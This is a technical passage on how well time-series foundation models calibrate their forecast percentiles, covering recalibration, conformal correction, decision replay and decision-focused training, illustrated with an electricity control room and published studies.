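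| | Low predictions | High predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| Hour 2 | 60% | 90% | 75% |

Overall coverage is exactly 80%, so the pooled error is zero. Coverage at each hour is 5 points off, so the per-step error is 5 points. The four groups are off by 10, 20, 20 and 10 points, so the value-conditioned error is 15 points. The pooled error never exceeds the per-step error, and the per-step error never exceeds the value-conditioned error, because averaging coverage before measuring its distance from 80% lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

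The next table gives some of the results, in percentage points and averaged over the 55 configurations.

| Model | Pooled error | Per-step error | Value-conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Moirai-Small | 5.3 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
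| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The per-step error was larger than the pooled error in 98% of model-dataset combinations, by 40% on average. Part of any such gap is noise, because coverage at single steps always fluctuates, so the researchers compared each gap with what chance alone would produce. Among the 686 combinations they could test, 82% had a significant gap between the pooled and per-step errors, and 65% had one between the per-step and value-conditioned errors.

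Sundial did worst. Its 80% range contained only 40% of outcomes, so outcomes fell outside it three times as often as they should have. Drawing more samples wouldn't have helped, as going from 100 to 500 changed the measures by at most 0.2 points. Sundial and Chronos-T5 were also badly wrong in the tails. At the 1st percentile, their coverage was off by 13 to 15 points, so roughly one outcome in seven fell below a value that only one in a hundred should.

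Pooling coverage over all the steps of a forecast can hide large errors at individual steps. Moirai-Small's 48-hour forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled out. Anyone using the percentile for the morning rush would have faced that hour's full error. Longer forecasts had larger errors at their worst step, which grew from 13 points for short forecasts to 30 for long ones across 21 configurations with forecasts of several lengths.

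### Predicted peaks and troughs

The value-conditioned errors matter most to someone who uses different percentiles for peaks and troughs. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile, compared with about 2% when it predicted low pollution. Chronos-T5-Small had the opposite problem with traffic speeds, which are lowest during congestion. When it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90th percentile, compared with only 4% when it predicted fast traffic. Both cases look good on average, with pooled errors of 1.5 and 3.1 points.

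In both cases the predictions were too extreme. The peaks were lower than forecast and the troughs were higher. The November study lists further examples, in which every share below should be 10%.

| Model and data | Below the 10th percentile: low / high predictions | Above the 90th percentile: low / high predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Base, daily electricity | 8% / 17% | 14% / 5% |
| TiRex, weekly electricity | 6% / 12% | 11% / 4% |
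| TabPFN-TS, mixed hourly series | 6% / 15% | 17% / 10% |

A likely cause is ordinary noise in the forecasts. A disproportionate number of the highest predictions are high by mistake, so the outcomes are closer to the usual range.

The effect on a decision depends on which percentile it uses. A control room that prepares for a high percentile at predicted peaks will tend to have more spare capacity than it intended, because outcomes exceed that percentile less often than they should. The unsafe choices are a low percentile at a peak and a high percentile at a trough. The wind farm makes the first choice when it promises the 25th percentile of its output on the windiest day of the year. If its model behaves like Moirai-Small did with pollution, the farm will fall short far more often than one day in four. A control room makes the second choice when it needs the 80th percentile at night because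 several stations are closed for repairs.

The researchers picked these examples because average coverage looked good and the value-dependent error was significant, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. Their estimation method assumes that coverage rises with the predicted value, so it detects forecasts that are too extreme but can miss forecasts that are too timid. A user should therefore check the direction of the error as well as its size.

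### Results that look more favourable

Other studies have found these models better calibrated. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six collections of series, from online reviews to heart rates, and concluded that the models are generally well calibrated. Pooled errors were close to or below 5 points on every collection except the monthly patent counts, and the models were not systematically overconfident in short forecasts. ARIMA and a neural network trained on the data did worse.

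The two studies mostly agree when compared on the same measure. Adler and colleagues used the pooled error, and on that measure TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which both studies tested, also scored about 5 points in November. The later study's results look worse because it adds two stricter measures and includes Sundial and Chronos-T5, which Adler and colleagues left out. Both studies found larger errors in long forecasts. According to Adler and colleagues, models that feed their own predictions back in become consistently overconfident, and more so when they can predict only a few steps at a time.

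Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found that calibration worsened most sharply as forecasts reached further ahead. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated 10 steps ahead, but at 1,800 steps their 80% ranges contained only about 7% and 24% of outcomes. TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within 6 points of the intended coverage throughout. The traffic record is long enough for only two forecasts of 1,800 steps, so the exact figures are unreliable, but TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 worsened similarly on share prices. On Polish electricity load, TiRex's coverage was off by 1 to 4 points and Sundial's by about 45, in line with Sundial's result in November.

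Results for a single model can also differ by dataset. On the German feeders, TabPFN-TS covered slightly more than its stated level. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026), which introduces a competing model, found that TabPFN-TS often covered too little on electricity prices, solar output and air quality. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), coverage at the foundation models' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles was always within 2 points of the stated level. A good published score is a reason to try a model, but the control room still has to check the model's coverage on its own evenings.

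### Relabelling the levels

If the count shows a consistent error, the simplest fix is recalibration, which keeps the model's numbers and corrects their percentile labels. Suppose the control room's past evenings gave these shares.

| Stated level | Tomorrow's value (MW) | Share of past outcomes at or below it | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 101 | 50% | 50th |
| 70th | 107 | 62% | 62nd |
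| 80th | 112 | 70% | 70th |
| 90th | 121 | 80% | 80th |
| 95th | 128 | 88% | 88th |

The control room wants a true 80th percentile, so it now reports 121 MW, the model's stated 90th. The corrected quantile is Q(g(τ)), where Q is the model's quantile function and g converts the level the user wants into the level to request from the model, here g(0.8) = 0.9. Correcting an overconfident model means requesting levels further from the median. A true 90th percentile would require a stated level above the 95th, which many quantile grids don't include.

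Isotonic recalibration, a common version, uses the rising curve that best fits the observed shares. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted it on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested it on the rest, using the 42 configurations with enough data. It cut the pooled error by 37%, the per-step error by 19% and the value-conditioned error by 15%. For Chronos-2's forecasts of daily traffic in Seattle, it raised the coverage of a 90% range from 77% to 91%.

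The worst models improved most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. The per-step error fell in only 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, so relabelling a forecast that is already decent is somewhat risky. When the researchers drew the calibration cases at random from the whole period, the three reductions were 67%, 35% and 24%. Those figures overstate the method's benefit, because a control room can't calibrate on future evenings.

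Three other ways of fitting the curve performed about equally well at the levels used for fitting but differed beyond them. When the curve was fitted between the 10th and 90th percentiles, isotonic recalibration did not help at the 1st and 99th. Platt scaling, which assumes a smooth S-shaped curve, cut the errors there by more than half.

A single curve can't correct errors that differ by hour, because it moves every hour in the same direction. In the two-hour example, the 80th percentile covered 85% of outcomes in hour 1 and 75% in hour 2. Requesting a higher level helps hour 2 but can only raise coverage in hour 1 further, and requesting a lower one does the reverse. The study proves a general limit:

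per-step error after relabelling ≥ ½ × (original per-step error − original pooled error).

In the example, that is 2.5 points, no matter how much data the control room has. For Moirai-Small's traffic forecasts in Seattle, relabelling raised the per-step error on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points. Errors that depend on the predicted value persist for the same reason. In the pollution and congestion cases, the gap between the per-step and value-conditioned errors was about 4 points before relabelling and 3.8 after.

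Fitting a separate curve for each hour, or for low and high predictions, can remove such errors, but it leaves less data for each curve. A year of evenings split into fifths gives each curve 73 cases, and the margin of 9 percentage points on each share is then as large as many of the errors to be corrected. It is usually better to start with two or three broad groups than with 24 hourly ones.

### Conformal correction

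Conformal methods also use past errors, but most of them adjust the forecast in megawatts and come with a guarantee. In the basic version, split conformal prediction, the control room sets aside some past evenings that the model didn't train on. For each evening, it subtracts the stated 80th percentile from the load. With 19 evenings, it adds the sixteenth smallest difference to tomorrow's forecast. If that difference is 9 MW, it reports 112 + 9 = 121 MW.

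The reasoning is the same as for a twenty-first sample. Tomorrow's difference is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the other 19, so the chance that it is no larger than the sixteenth smallest of them is 16/20, or 80%. This holds for any model, however inaccurate, and for any shape of distribution.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the evenings, including tomorrow's, are equally likely to have come in any order. A new factory, a cold spell or a gradual shift to electric heating breaks that assumption. Like the pooled error, the guarantee is also only an average over all evenings, so too many shortages at predicted peaks can be offset by too few on other evenings.

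A coverage guarantee can fail when the past cases used for calibration are unrepresentative. In *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting* (2026), power cuts had removed many afternoon hours from about 144 calibration cases, and a range with guaranteed 90% coverage contained only 84% of outcomes. A second model, pretrained on other data, reached 94% with a range 14% narrower, so a better forecast made the correction less sensitive to the missing hours. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) notes that foundation models have an advantage here because they need no local training, so a user can keep nearly all local data for calibration.

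Adaptive methods give up the assumption of exchangeability and adjust after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the level that the method uses:

new miss rate = old miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − 1 if the outcome fell outside, or 0 if it didn't).

After a miss, the method aims for a lower miss rate next time, which widens the range, and after a success it narrows the range slightly. Over time, the average share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to defeat the method. The researchers applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed correction had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed near the 90% target for all 12.

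The guarantee can be too loose to be useful for a long time. After T outcomes, the share of misses is within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of a 10% target. With the researchers' choice of γ = 0.005, that is 181/T, or almost 50 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts. This is the worst case, and typical results are much better. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the range swing between too wide and too narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that adapts to the size of the drift and has guarantees for shorter periods.

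The quantile tracker, which Ding and colleagues explain and extend, is simpler still. It keeps a running correction in megawatts:

new correction = old correction − η × (1 if the outcome was covered, or 0 if it wasn't, − τ).

With τ = 0.8 and η = 5 MW, each evening with a shortage raises the correction by 4 MW, and each evening without one lowers it by 1 MW. These changes cancel out when one evening in five has a shortage. If the model is never wrong by more than 40 MW and the correction starts at zero, coverage over T evenings is within 9/T of 80%, which is about 2.5 percentage points after a year.

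When several percentiles are tracked separately, they can cross, so that a lower percentile exceeds a higher one. On forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, the corrected percentiles crossed at 87% of time steps. Ding and colleagues prove that sorting them can destroy the coverage guarantee, although it never raises the total pinball loss. Their method, MultiQT, puts the percentiles in order before issuing them, then updates each correction based on how the issued value performed. It achieved almost perfect calibration for one team's forecasts of deaths in California, which had been too low and too narrow.

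| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Response to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Nothing beyond the past data | Past errors continue | None until refitted |
| Split conformal | Average coverage for the next case | Past and future are exchangeable | None until refitted |
| Adaptive conformal | Long-run coverage | Outcomes keep arriving | After each outcome |
| Quantile tracker, MultiQT | Long-run coverage | As above, and forecast errors have a limit | After each outcome |

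Long-run coverage is a weak guarantee for a grid, because a control room could be short every other evening in winter and hardly ever in summer and still meet it. Running a separate correction for each season or type of day helps. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* tested this approach on calm, active and volatile workloads. With a single correction, a 90% range covered 93.9%, 89.5% and 87.3% of outcomes respectively. When the correction accounted for the type of workload, the range covered 88.4%, 88.4% and 88.0%.

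The same study also tested whether the correction is worth applying to every model. One model had learned its error sizes mostly from a period before the data centre became busier, and its 90% range covered between 63% and 82% of outcomes, depending on the task. The correction raised that to between 87% and 88%. A second model was already well calibrated, and the correction changed its coverage by less than one percentage point, widened its day-ahead range from 10.9 to 12.6 kW and made its forecast slightly less accurate overall. If a control room's percentiles pass the count, both by hour and by predicted value, its staff can leave them uncorrected and repeat the count every few months.

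## Testing the choice of percentile on past decisions

Outcomes can fall below a percentile as often as they should, and it can still be the wrong one to report. The control room may have misjudged how its costs grow, or left out a constraint such as a station that takes hours to start. It can test the whole choice with decision replay, which means rerunning its past decisions with a different percentile, leaving everything else as it was, and calculating what each evening would have cost.

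### Replaying past evenings

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the costs of a missing and a spare megawatt, and any other penalties, before looking at results. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust them until they favour the percentile already in use.
2. Collect past forecasts exactly as the model issued them, with the outcomes.
3. For each of several levels, work out what the control room would have done on each evening and what it would have cost.
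4. Plot the average cost against the level and find the lowest point.
5. Try that level on later evenings that played no part in the choice, and compare its cost there with that of the level from the cost formula.

We use the overconfident model from the relabelling example, with costs of 4 and 1. For simplicity, we assume that it returned the same twenty samples every evening and that loads were spread evenly between the values listed below.

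| Stated percentile | Number reported (MW) | Outcomes at or below it | Average cost above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 101 | 50% | 12.95 |
| 70th | 107 | 62% | 5.75 |
| 80th | 112 | 70% | 2.25 |
| 90th | 121 | 80% | 0 |
| 95th | 128 | 88% | 1.40 |

The replay favours the stated 90th percentile, as relabelling did. With proportional costs and accurate percentiles, the replay would return the same level as the formula. It is more useful when the decision has features that the formula leaves out. *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* (2026) gives a cloud computing example in which a missing unit costs 5 and a spare one costs 1. Its replay rounds each capacity request up, applies it after a delay, blocks further changes for a while, and charges for every change. A second replay without the rounding, delay and blocking shows how much those constraints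 add to the cost.

An organisation that has a target instead of costs can search for the percentile that just meets the target. *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks* (2026) does this for satellite internet speeds, where forecasting too high is the harmful error. The method trains models at several low percentiles, then looks for the highest one that keeps the risk of overestimation within a set budget on calibration data.

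The shape of the plot matters as well as its lowest point. In *CloudCons* (2026), a benchmark for packing cloud workloads onto fewer machines, the rate of capacity violations changed sharply between the 40th and 60th percentiles but was stable from the 70th to the 90th. *CloudCons* recommends the 40th to 60th where cost matters most and at least the 80th for critical services. But on two of its more unpredictable data sets, a higher percentile greatly reduced the risk with little loss of utilisation, so such general advice is only a starting point.

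Replay also assumes that a different decision would not have changed the outcome. This is reasonable for electricity load on most evenings, but a shop that sold out can't replay a larger order because its records don't show the sales it missed.

### Levels tuned on few cases

Average costs are noisy. In the example above, reporting 121 MW instead of 112 costs 9 more on the 70% of evenings when load is at or below 112 MW, and saves 36 on the 20% when it is above 121. The average saving is 2.25, but the standard deviation from one evening to the next is about 18.6, so it would take about 270 independent evenings for the average saving to reach twice its standard error. Counting outcomes would reveal the same fault in about 100 evenings. The control room should therefore use the count to find inaccurate percentiles and replay to find problems the count can't detect.

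A percentile level tuned on past evenings has roughly the same sampling error as a percentile read from the same number of samples, so tuning the 80th percentile on 20 evenings adds about 5% to the average cost. If the model's percentiles were already accurate, tuning only makes the forecasts worse. At the 95th percentile, 20 evenings contain about one shortage, so the result depends almost entirely on what happened that evening. The lowest cost on the plot also underestimates the cost on future evenings, just as the lowest average cost over a set of samples underestimates the true expected cost.

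A search on a very large data set can disappoint too. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*, used more than 5 million online orders from July 2023 to November 2024 to predict how many days early or late each order would arrive. To turn a distribution into one number, they tried percentiles from 0 to 100 on validation data and kept the one that minimized

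RMSE + β × RMSE of late orders + γ × RMSE of early orders.

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared miss, here in days. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0, errors on late orders counted extra. The cost formula doesn't apply to this loss, because the loss squares the errors and treats late orders as a separate group.

The table gives results for the last two months, which were kept for testing. Both conformal methods build a distribution from past errors, but the grouped one uses only errors from similar predictions. The last column is the overall error plus half the late-order error, as in the formula.

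| Method | Correct day | Late orders identified | RMSE, all orders | RMSE, late orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's existing rules | 49.5% | 3.8% | 1.66 | 2.99 | 3.16 |
| Conformal, median | 60.2% | 73.4% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Conformal, tuned percentile | 54.3% | 79.4% | 1.05 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Grouped conformal, median | 61.5% | 63.2% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Grouped conformal, tuned percentile | 50.6% | 76.7% | 1.12 | 1.47 | 1.86 |

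The tuned percentiles identified more late orders than the median did, but in both cases their loss was slightly higher, even though the search had chosen them to minimize it. The later months may have differed from the validation period, or rounding the predictions to whole days may have cancelled the gain. A company that mainly wants to catch late orders could still prefer the tuned version, but that would mean it values them more than β = 0.5 implies, so it should raise β and search again. It should not judge the result by the late-order error alone, because that measure covers only orders that turned out to be late.

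### Comparing models at the level in use

A forecaster choosing between models should compare their pinball loss at the percentile the decision uses, because the model with the smaller error at the median can be worse at that percentile. Suppose the twenty peak-hour samples are the true distribution of load. One model gives 101 MW for the median and 105 MW for the 80th percentile, and another gives 104 MW and 112 MW. The first model has the smaller average error at the median, 9.25 MW against 9.55 MW. But a control room with costs of 4 for under-forecasting and 1 for over-forecasting uses the 80th percentile, where the first model has a pinball loss of 4.89 and the second 4.24. Choosing the first model would raise the average cost by 15%.

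*Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Forecasting Models by Multi-Echelon Inventory Cost* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) compared seven models on the daily sales of one Walmart food department in California, testing them on the final 28 days. Each unit left over cost 1, and each unit short cost 2, 5 or 10. At a shortage cost of 5, ordering with the lowest-cost model was 18.7% cheaper than ordering as many units as had sold the previous day. The two best models were neural networks: an LSTM, which processes the series step by step, and a temporal CNN, which detects patterns across long stretches of it.

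| Model | RMSE | Average shortage | Average surplus | Cost, shortage at 2 | At 5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |

The LSTM was more accurate, but the temporal CNN's forecasts led to lower costs once a missing unit cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a spare one. The shortage and surplus columns, derived from the published costs, suggest that this is because the CNN's forecasts were slightly higher, which helps when shortages are expensive.

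The study is weak evidence about which network to use. Marik and colleagues set the order quantity to each model's point forecast regardless of the shortage cost, whereas the formula gives the 67th, 83rd and 91st percentiles. No model met more than 63% of demand. The comparison therefore mixes a model's quality with how high it forecasts, and doesn't show which network would be cheaper if each supplied the 83rd percentile.

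### Capacity on a national network

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CENTILE*, built a foundation model for data from computer systems and tested it by decision replay. One of the two tests concerns a national internet provider that sets each hour's capacity at a chosen percentile of forecast traffic. A violation occurs when traffic exceeds that capacity. The table gives the violation rates on 3,000 later stretches of data.

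| Level | Intended violation rate | CENTILE | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 42.8% | 48.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17.5% | 23.0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.0% | 13.1% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 4.7% | Not available |

CENTILE had fewer violations at every level, but any model can achieve that by forecasting higher. At level 0.5, its forecast was about the 57th percentile, and Chronos-Bolt was closer to a true median. At 0.8 and 0.9, the levels a provider is more likely to use, CENTILE was closer than Chronos-Bolt to the intended rate.

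A fairer test compares methods at equal spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues compared CENTILE with a rule that operators use, an average of past traffic that gives recent hours more weight. With similar spare capacity, CENTILE reduced violations from 20.5% to 9.0%.

Chronos-Bolt's quantile grid stops at 0.9, so a provider using it as supplied could not get below 13.1%. Relabelling its levels or extrapolating the tail would probably have helped. CENTILE also had the advantage of being trained on earlier traffic from the same network. The test doesn't identify a best level, because it assigns no costs to violations or spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues refer to the newsvendor formula for choosing the level.

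### Job lengths on a supercomputer

Their other test used records from Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Its users set a time limit for each job, usually one far longer than the job needs. The median limit was six hours, while the median job took about 21 minutes. Zhang and colleagues replayed 48,826 jobs from two weeks of records, changing only the job-length estimates given to the scheduler.

The scheduler handles jobs in order of arrival. When the first job in the queue needs more nodes (individual computers) than are free, the scheduler uses the estimates to project when running jobs will finish, and reserves nodes for that time. A job further back may start early (this is called backfilling) only if it is estimated to finish before the reservation begins, or if it fits on nodes outside the reservation.

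The measure of success is the mean slowdown, where a job's slowdown is its waiting and running time divided by its running time. A 20-minute job that waits 40 minutes has a slowdown of 3. (A floor on the running time keeps very short jobs from dominating the average.)

| Source of the estimate | 20,000 nodes | 23,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| User's time limit | 94.8 | 53.1 |
| 90th percentile of the user's past jobs | 56.6 | 37.6 |
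| Average of the user's last two jobs | 24.3 | 23.1 |
| Decision trees trained for a quantile | 25.4 | 19.7 |
| CENTILE, level 0.5 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| True job length | 17.7 | 28.9 |

Zhang and colleagues varied CENTILE's level from 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.5 and 0.6 it beat every other estimate at both sizes, and at 0.8 it still beat the users' limits and the 90th percentile of past jobs. The replay doesn't show whether 0.5 or 0.6 is better. With 23,000 nodes, their mean slowdowns were 15.5 and 16.1, a difference smaller than the 1.1 by which results at 0.5 varied between training runs. At level 0.6, CENTILE also had the lowest mean slowdown in each of five further months, including two for which the model had trained only on April's jobs.

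At 23,000 nodes, CENTILE's estimates produced a much better schedule than the true job lengths did. The cost formula can't account for this, because it assumes that each error has its own cost and that a perfect forecast has none, so no pair of costs could make an estimate better than the truth. In the scheduler, the effect of one estimate depends on the other jobs. An estimate that is far too long keeps a short job out of a gap it would have fitted. But when estimates are slightly too long, jobs finish earlier than expected, and short jobs can move into the gaps this opens, whereas exact estimates leave no slack in the reservations. At 20,000 nodes the true lengths did better than CENTILE, so the benefit of slack depends on how crowded the machine is.

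Choosing the level from a theoretical guarantee would have given a much higher one. Zhang and colleagues show that if a reservation depends on J running jobs, the chance that any of them overruns its estimate is at most J × (1 − level). With ten jobs, guaranteeing a chance of at most 10% requires the 99th percentile. A scheduler that followed this rule would have reliable reservations, but its long estimates would leave few gaps for short jobs.

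### Orders that can be revised

Replay is also necessary when a decision can be changed as new forecasts arrive. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a seller who orders goods three periods ahead and can revise the order twice. Adding a unit at the first revision costs an extra 20–30% of the normal unit cost, and cancelling one costs 30–50%. Both charges double at the second revision.

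The seller can choose between two forecasters. Average demand is 20 units, and each forecaster's first forecast puts half its probability near the truth and half about 8 units away. That distance halves with each update. The stable forecaster's error stays on the same side of the truth, while the unstable one's switches sides with each update. Over 10,000 periods, the two were equally accurate at each stage, measured by pinball loss averaged over all levels. The table gives the average profit per period for two selling prices.

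| Ordering strategy | Price 10, unstable | Price 10, stable | Price 5, unstable | Price 5, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing percentile every time | 162.46 | 163.81 | 63.61 | 64.96 |
| Median twice, then profit-maximizing percentile | 162.40 | 164.41 | 63.21 | 65.39 |
| Single order at the last moment | 150.67 | 150.67 | 52.26 | 52.26 |

When forecasts were stable, the seller earned more by ordering the median at first than by ordering the percentile given by the single-order formula, which is about the 85th at a price of 10. That formula treats a unit missing from the first order as a lost sale, but the seller can still add it later for a surcharge. If the next forecast were certain, being a unit short would cost about 25% of the unit cost and having one too many about 40%, so the best first order would be near the 38th percentile, which is closer to the median than to the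 85th. When forecasts were unstable, ordering the median early was slightly worse.

The gains from stability were only 1–3%, and the simulation exaggerates the swings to make the effect visible. But the two forecasters would have ranked equal on pinball loss at each stage. A control room that schedules stations three days ahead and revises the plan daily should replay the whole sequence of forecasts, including the cost of each change.

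### Language models with access to forecasts

Organisations have begun to let language models make such decisions with forecasting tools. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested this on 1,091 cases of electricity demand in the United States and 160 of cycle hire in London. The language model had to set capacity for eight three-hour blocks, one or seven days ahead. A spare unit cost 0.3 and a missing one cost 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the time. For a single hour, the capacity with the lowest expected cost is therefore the 77th, 83rd or 87th percentile of the demand forecast, respectively.

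A shared tool converted any forecast into the capacities with the lowest expected cost, so the model's main task was to decide which forecasts were worth buying. The score gives equal weight to the excess cost of the capacities and the share of the forecasting budget spent, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Capacity cost | Forecast credits spent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3044 | 2,802 | 0.396 |
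| Past demand at the same hour, free | 0.3165 | 0 | 0.515 |
| Chronos-Bolt Tiny every time | 0.3087 | 39,100 | 0.601 |
| Chronos-2 every time | 0.3050 | 108,783 | 0.865 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning | 0.3649 | 1,209 | 1.047 |
| Perfect knowledge of demand | 0.2676 | – | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score, mostly by buying few forecasts. The credits used to buy them are an artificial price based on computing time, and Chronos-Bolt Tiny needs only 7.5 milliseconds for a 50-hour forecast. For a control room that pays almost nothing to run a model, capacity cost is the more relevant measure, and Astra's was almost the same as that of the fixed policy of always using Chronos-2. When Nagashima repeated 100 cases, Astra again ranked first, but the sample was too small to confirm that it was better than the best fixed policy.

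All eight configurations of smaller, locally run models did worse than the free method based on past demand. Two rarely submitted a valid plan, and one of them used up its 12 tool calls in 1,245 of the 1,251 cases. Access to foundation-model forecasts made the score significantly worse for two configurations. Anyone who delegates the choice to a language model should include a simple fixed rule in the replay for comparison.

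### Training a model on the decision's cost

All these methods take a finished forecast and choose what to do with it. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to minimize the cost of the resulting decisions. Liu (2026) argues for this approach in *Decision-Focused Learning* because a more accurate prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision. A model has limited capacity, and ordinary training may use it on outcomes that hardly affect the cost.

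When costs are proportional to the size of the error, the two approaches are nearly the same, because training with pinball loss at the 80th percentile is training on the decision's cost. The dispute is about models of the whole distribution and about more complicated costs.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) finds that when none of the curves a model can produce matches the true distribution, choosing the curve by the cost of its decisions works better than estimating the distribution first and then choosing the decision. When one of the curves does match and there is enough data, estimating first works better.

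The peak-hour samples illustrate the first case. A normal curve with their mean and standard deviation has a 95th percentile of about 126 MW, but with a cost ratio of 19, the best number to report is at least 128 MW. Reporting 126 MW raises the average cost by about 6%. Fitting the curve to the cost would correct that percentile but make others, which this control room doesn't use, less accurate.

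Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, try to keep the whole distribution useful. During training, the model draws samples, software finds the action with the lowest average cost over them, and the loss includes what that action would have cost given the actual outcome:

loss = (1 − w) × energy score + w × cost of the chosen action.

Many wrong distributions lead to the right action, so the energy score, which measures overall quality, is needed alongside the decision cost. With the decision cost alone, the model's samples degenerated.

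One test concerned a North Sea wind farm whose operator promises its output six hours ahead. Above about 22 metres per second, the turbines shut down and output drops to zero, so an operator who has promised full power faces a large penalty. This happens in about 5% of cases. With w = 0.9, the decision cost for a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, fell by 11% at wind speeds near and above the shutdown point. Results were slightly worse at speeds just below that range, where the turbines run at full power. Over all cases, the decision cost hardly changed.

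That last result matters most to the farm, which pays for every hour. Raeth and Ludwig also grouped the cases by the wind speed that actually occurred, which favours any model that predicts strong winds more often. They did find that the model became better at predicting the cost of its own decisions. The same was true in a test on frost protection in Berlin, where the overall decision cost again stayed mostly the same. Frost occurs in about 25% of observations there, so ordinary training already covers it well.

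Evidence from other decisions is mixed. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) tests decision-focused forecasts for battery operators, who buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. On the Indian day-ahead market, a plain average of three statistical forecasts beat every decision-focused version. The ranking was the same in a German test.

The main objection to decision-focused training is that costs change and differ between users, which is a problem for any forecast with costs built in. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) also argues that general accuracy is a poor guide to decisions, and notes that the costs are specific to a particular decision-maker. Raeth and Ludwig accept that their method needs a separate model for each decision-maker. If a missing megawatt becomes twice as expensive, a control room that has the full forecast distribution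 can move from the 80th percentile to the 89th the same day. A model trained on the old cost may be least accurate where the new decision needs accuracy.

How much a change in cost matters has to be tested. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) fine-tunes a model for decisions about financial transactions using one assumed cost of a false alarm, then tests it with true costs ranging from a quarter of that cost to eight times it. The fine-tuned model kept its advantage, but the paper recalculated the decision threshold for each new cost, which is possible only because the model still outputs probabilities.

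Omniprediction research aims for a single forecast that serves many users. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) notes that the same predictions often inform several decisions whose costs are unknown at training time. Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to quantile grids in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses*. A forecast that is nearly the best on one error measure may do poorly on another, so their method combines several forecasters and aims to match the best of them on every suitable measure at once. They demonstrate it on forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations.

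The worst-case guarantee is loose for small data sets. With losses scaled to at most 1, the average shortfall against the best forecaster is at most 4 × √(ln(mNB) / T), for m possible values, N levels, B forecasters and T outcomes. With 100 values, nine levels and five forecasters, the bound is 0.61 after a year of daily forecasts, which is too large to be reassuring. A control room that combines forecasters in this way would still have to replay its own past decisions to learn whether the combination costs less than its present model.
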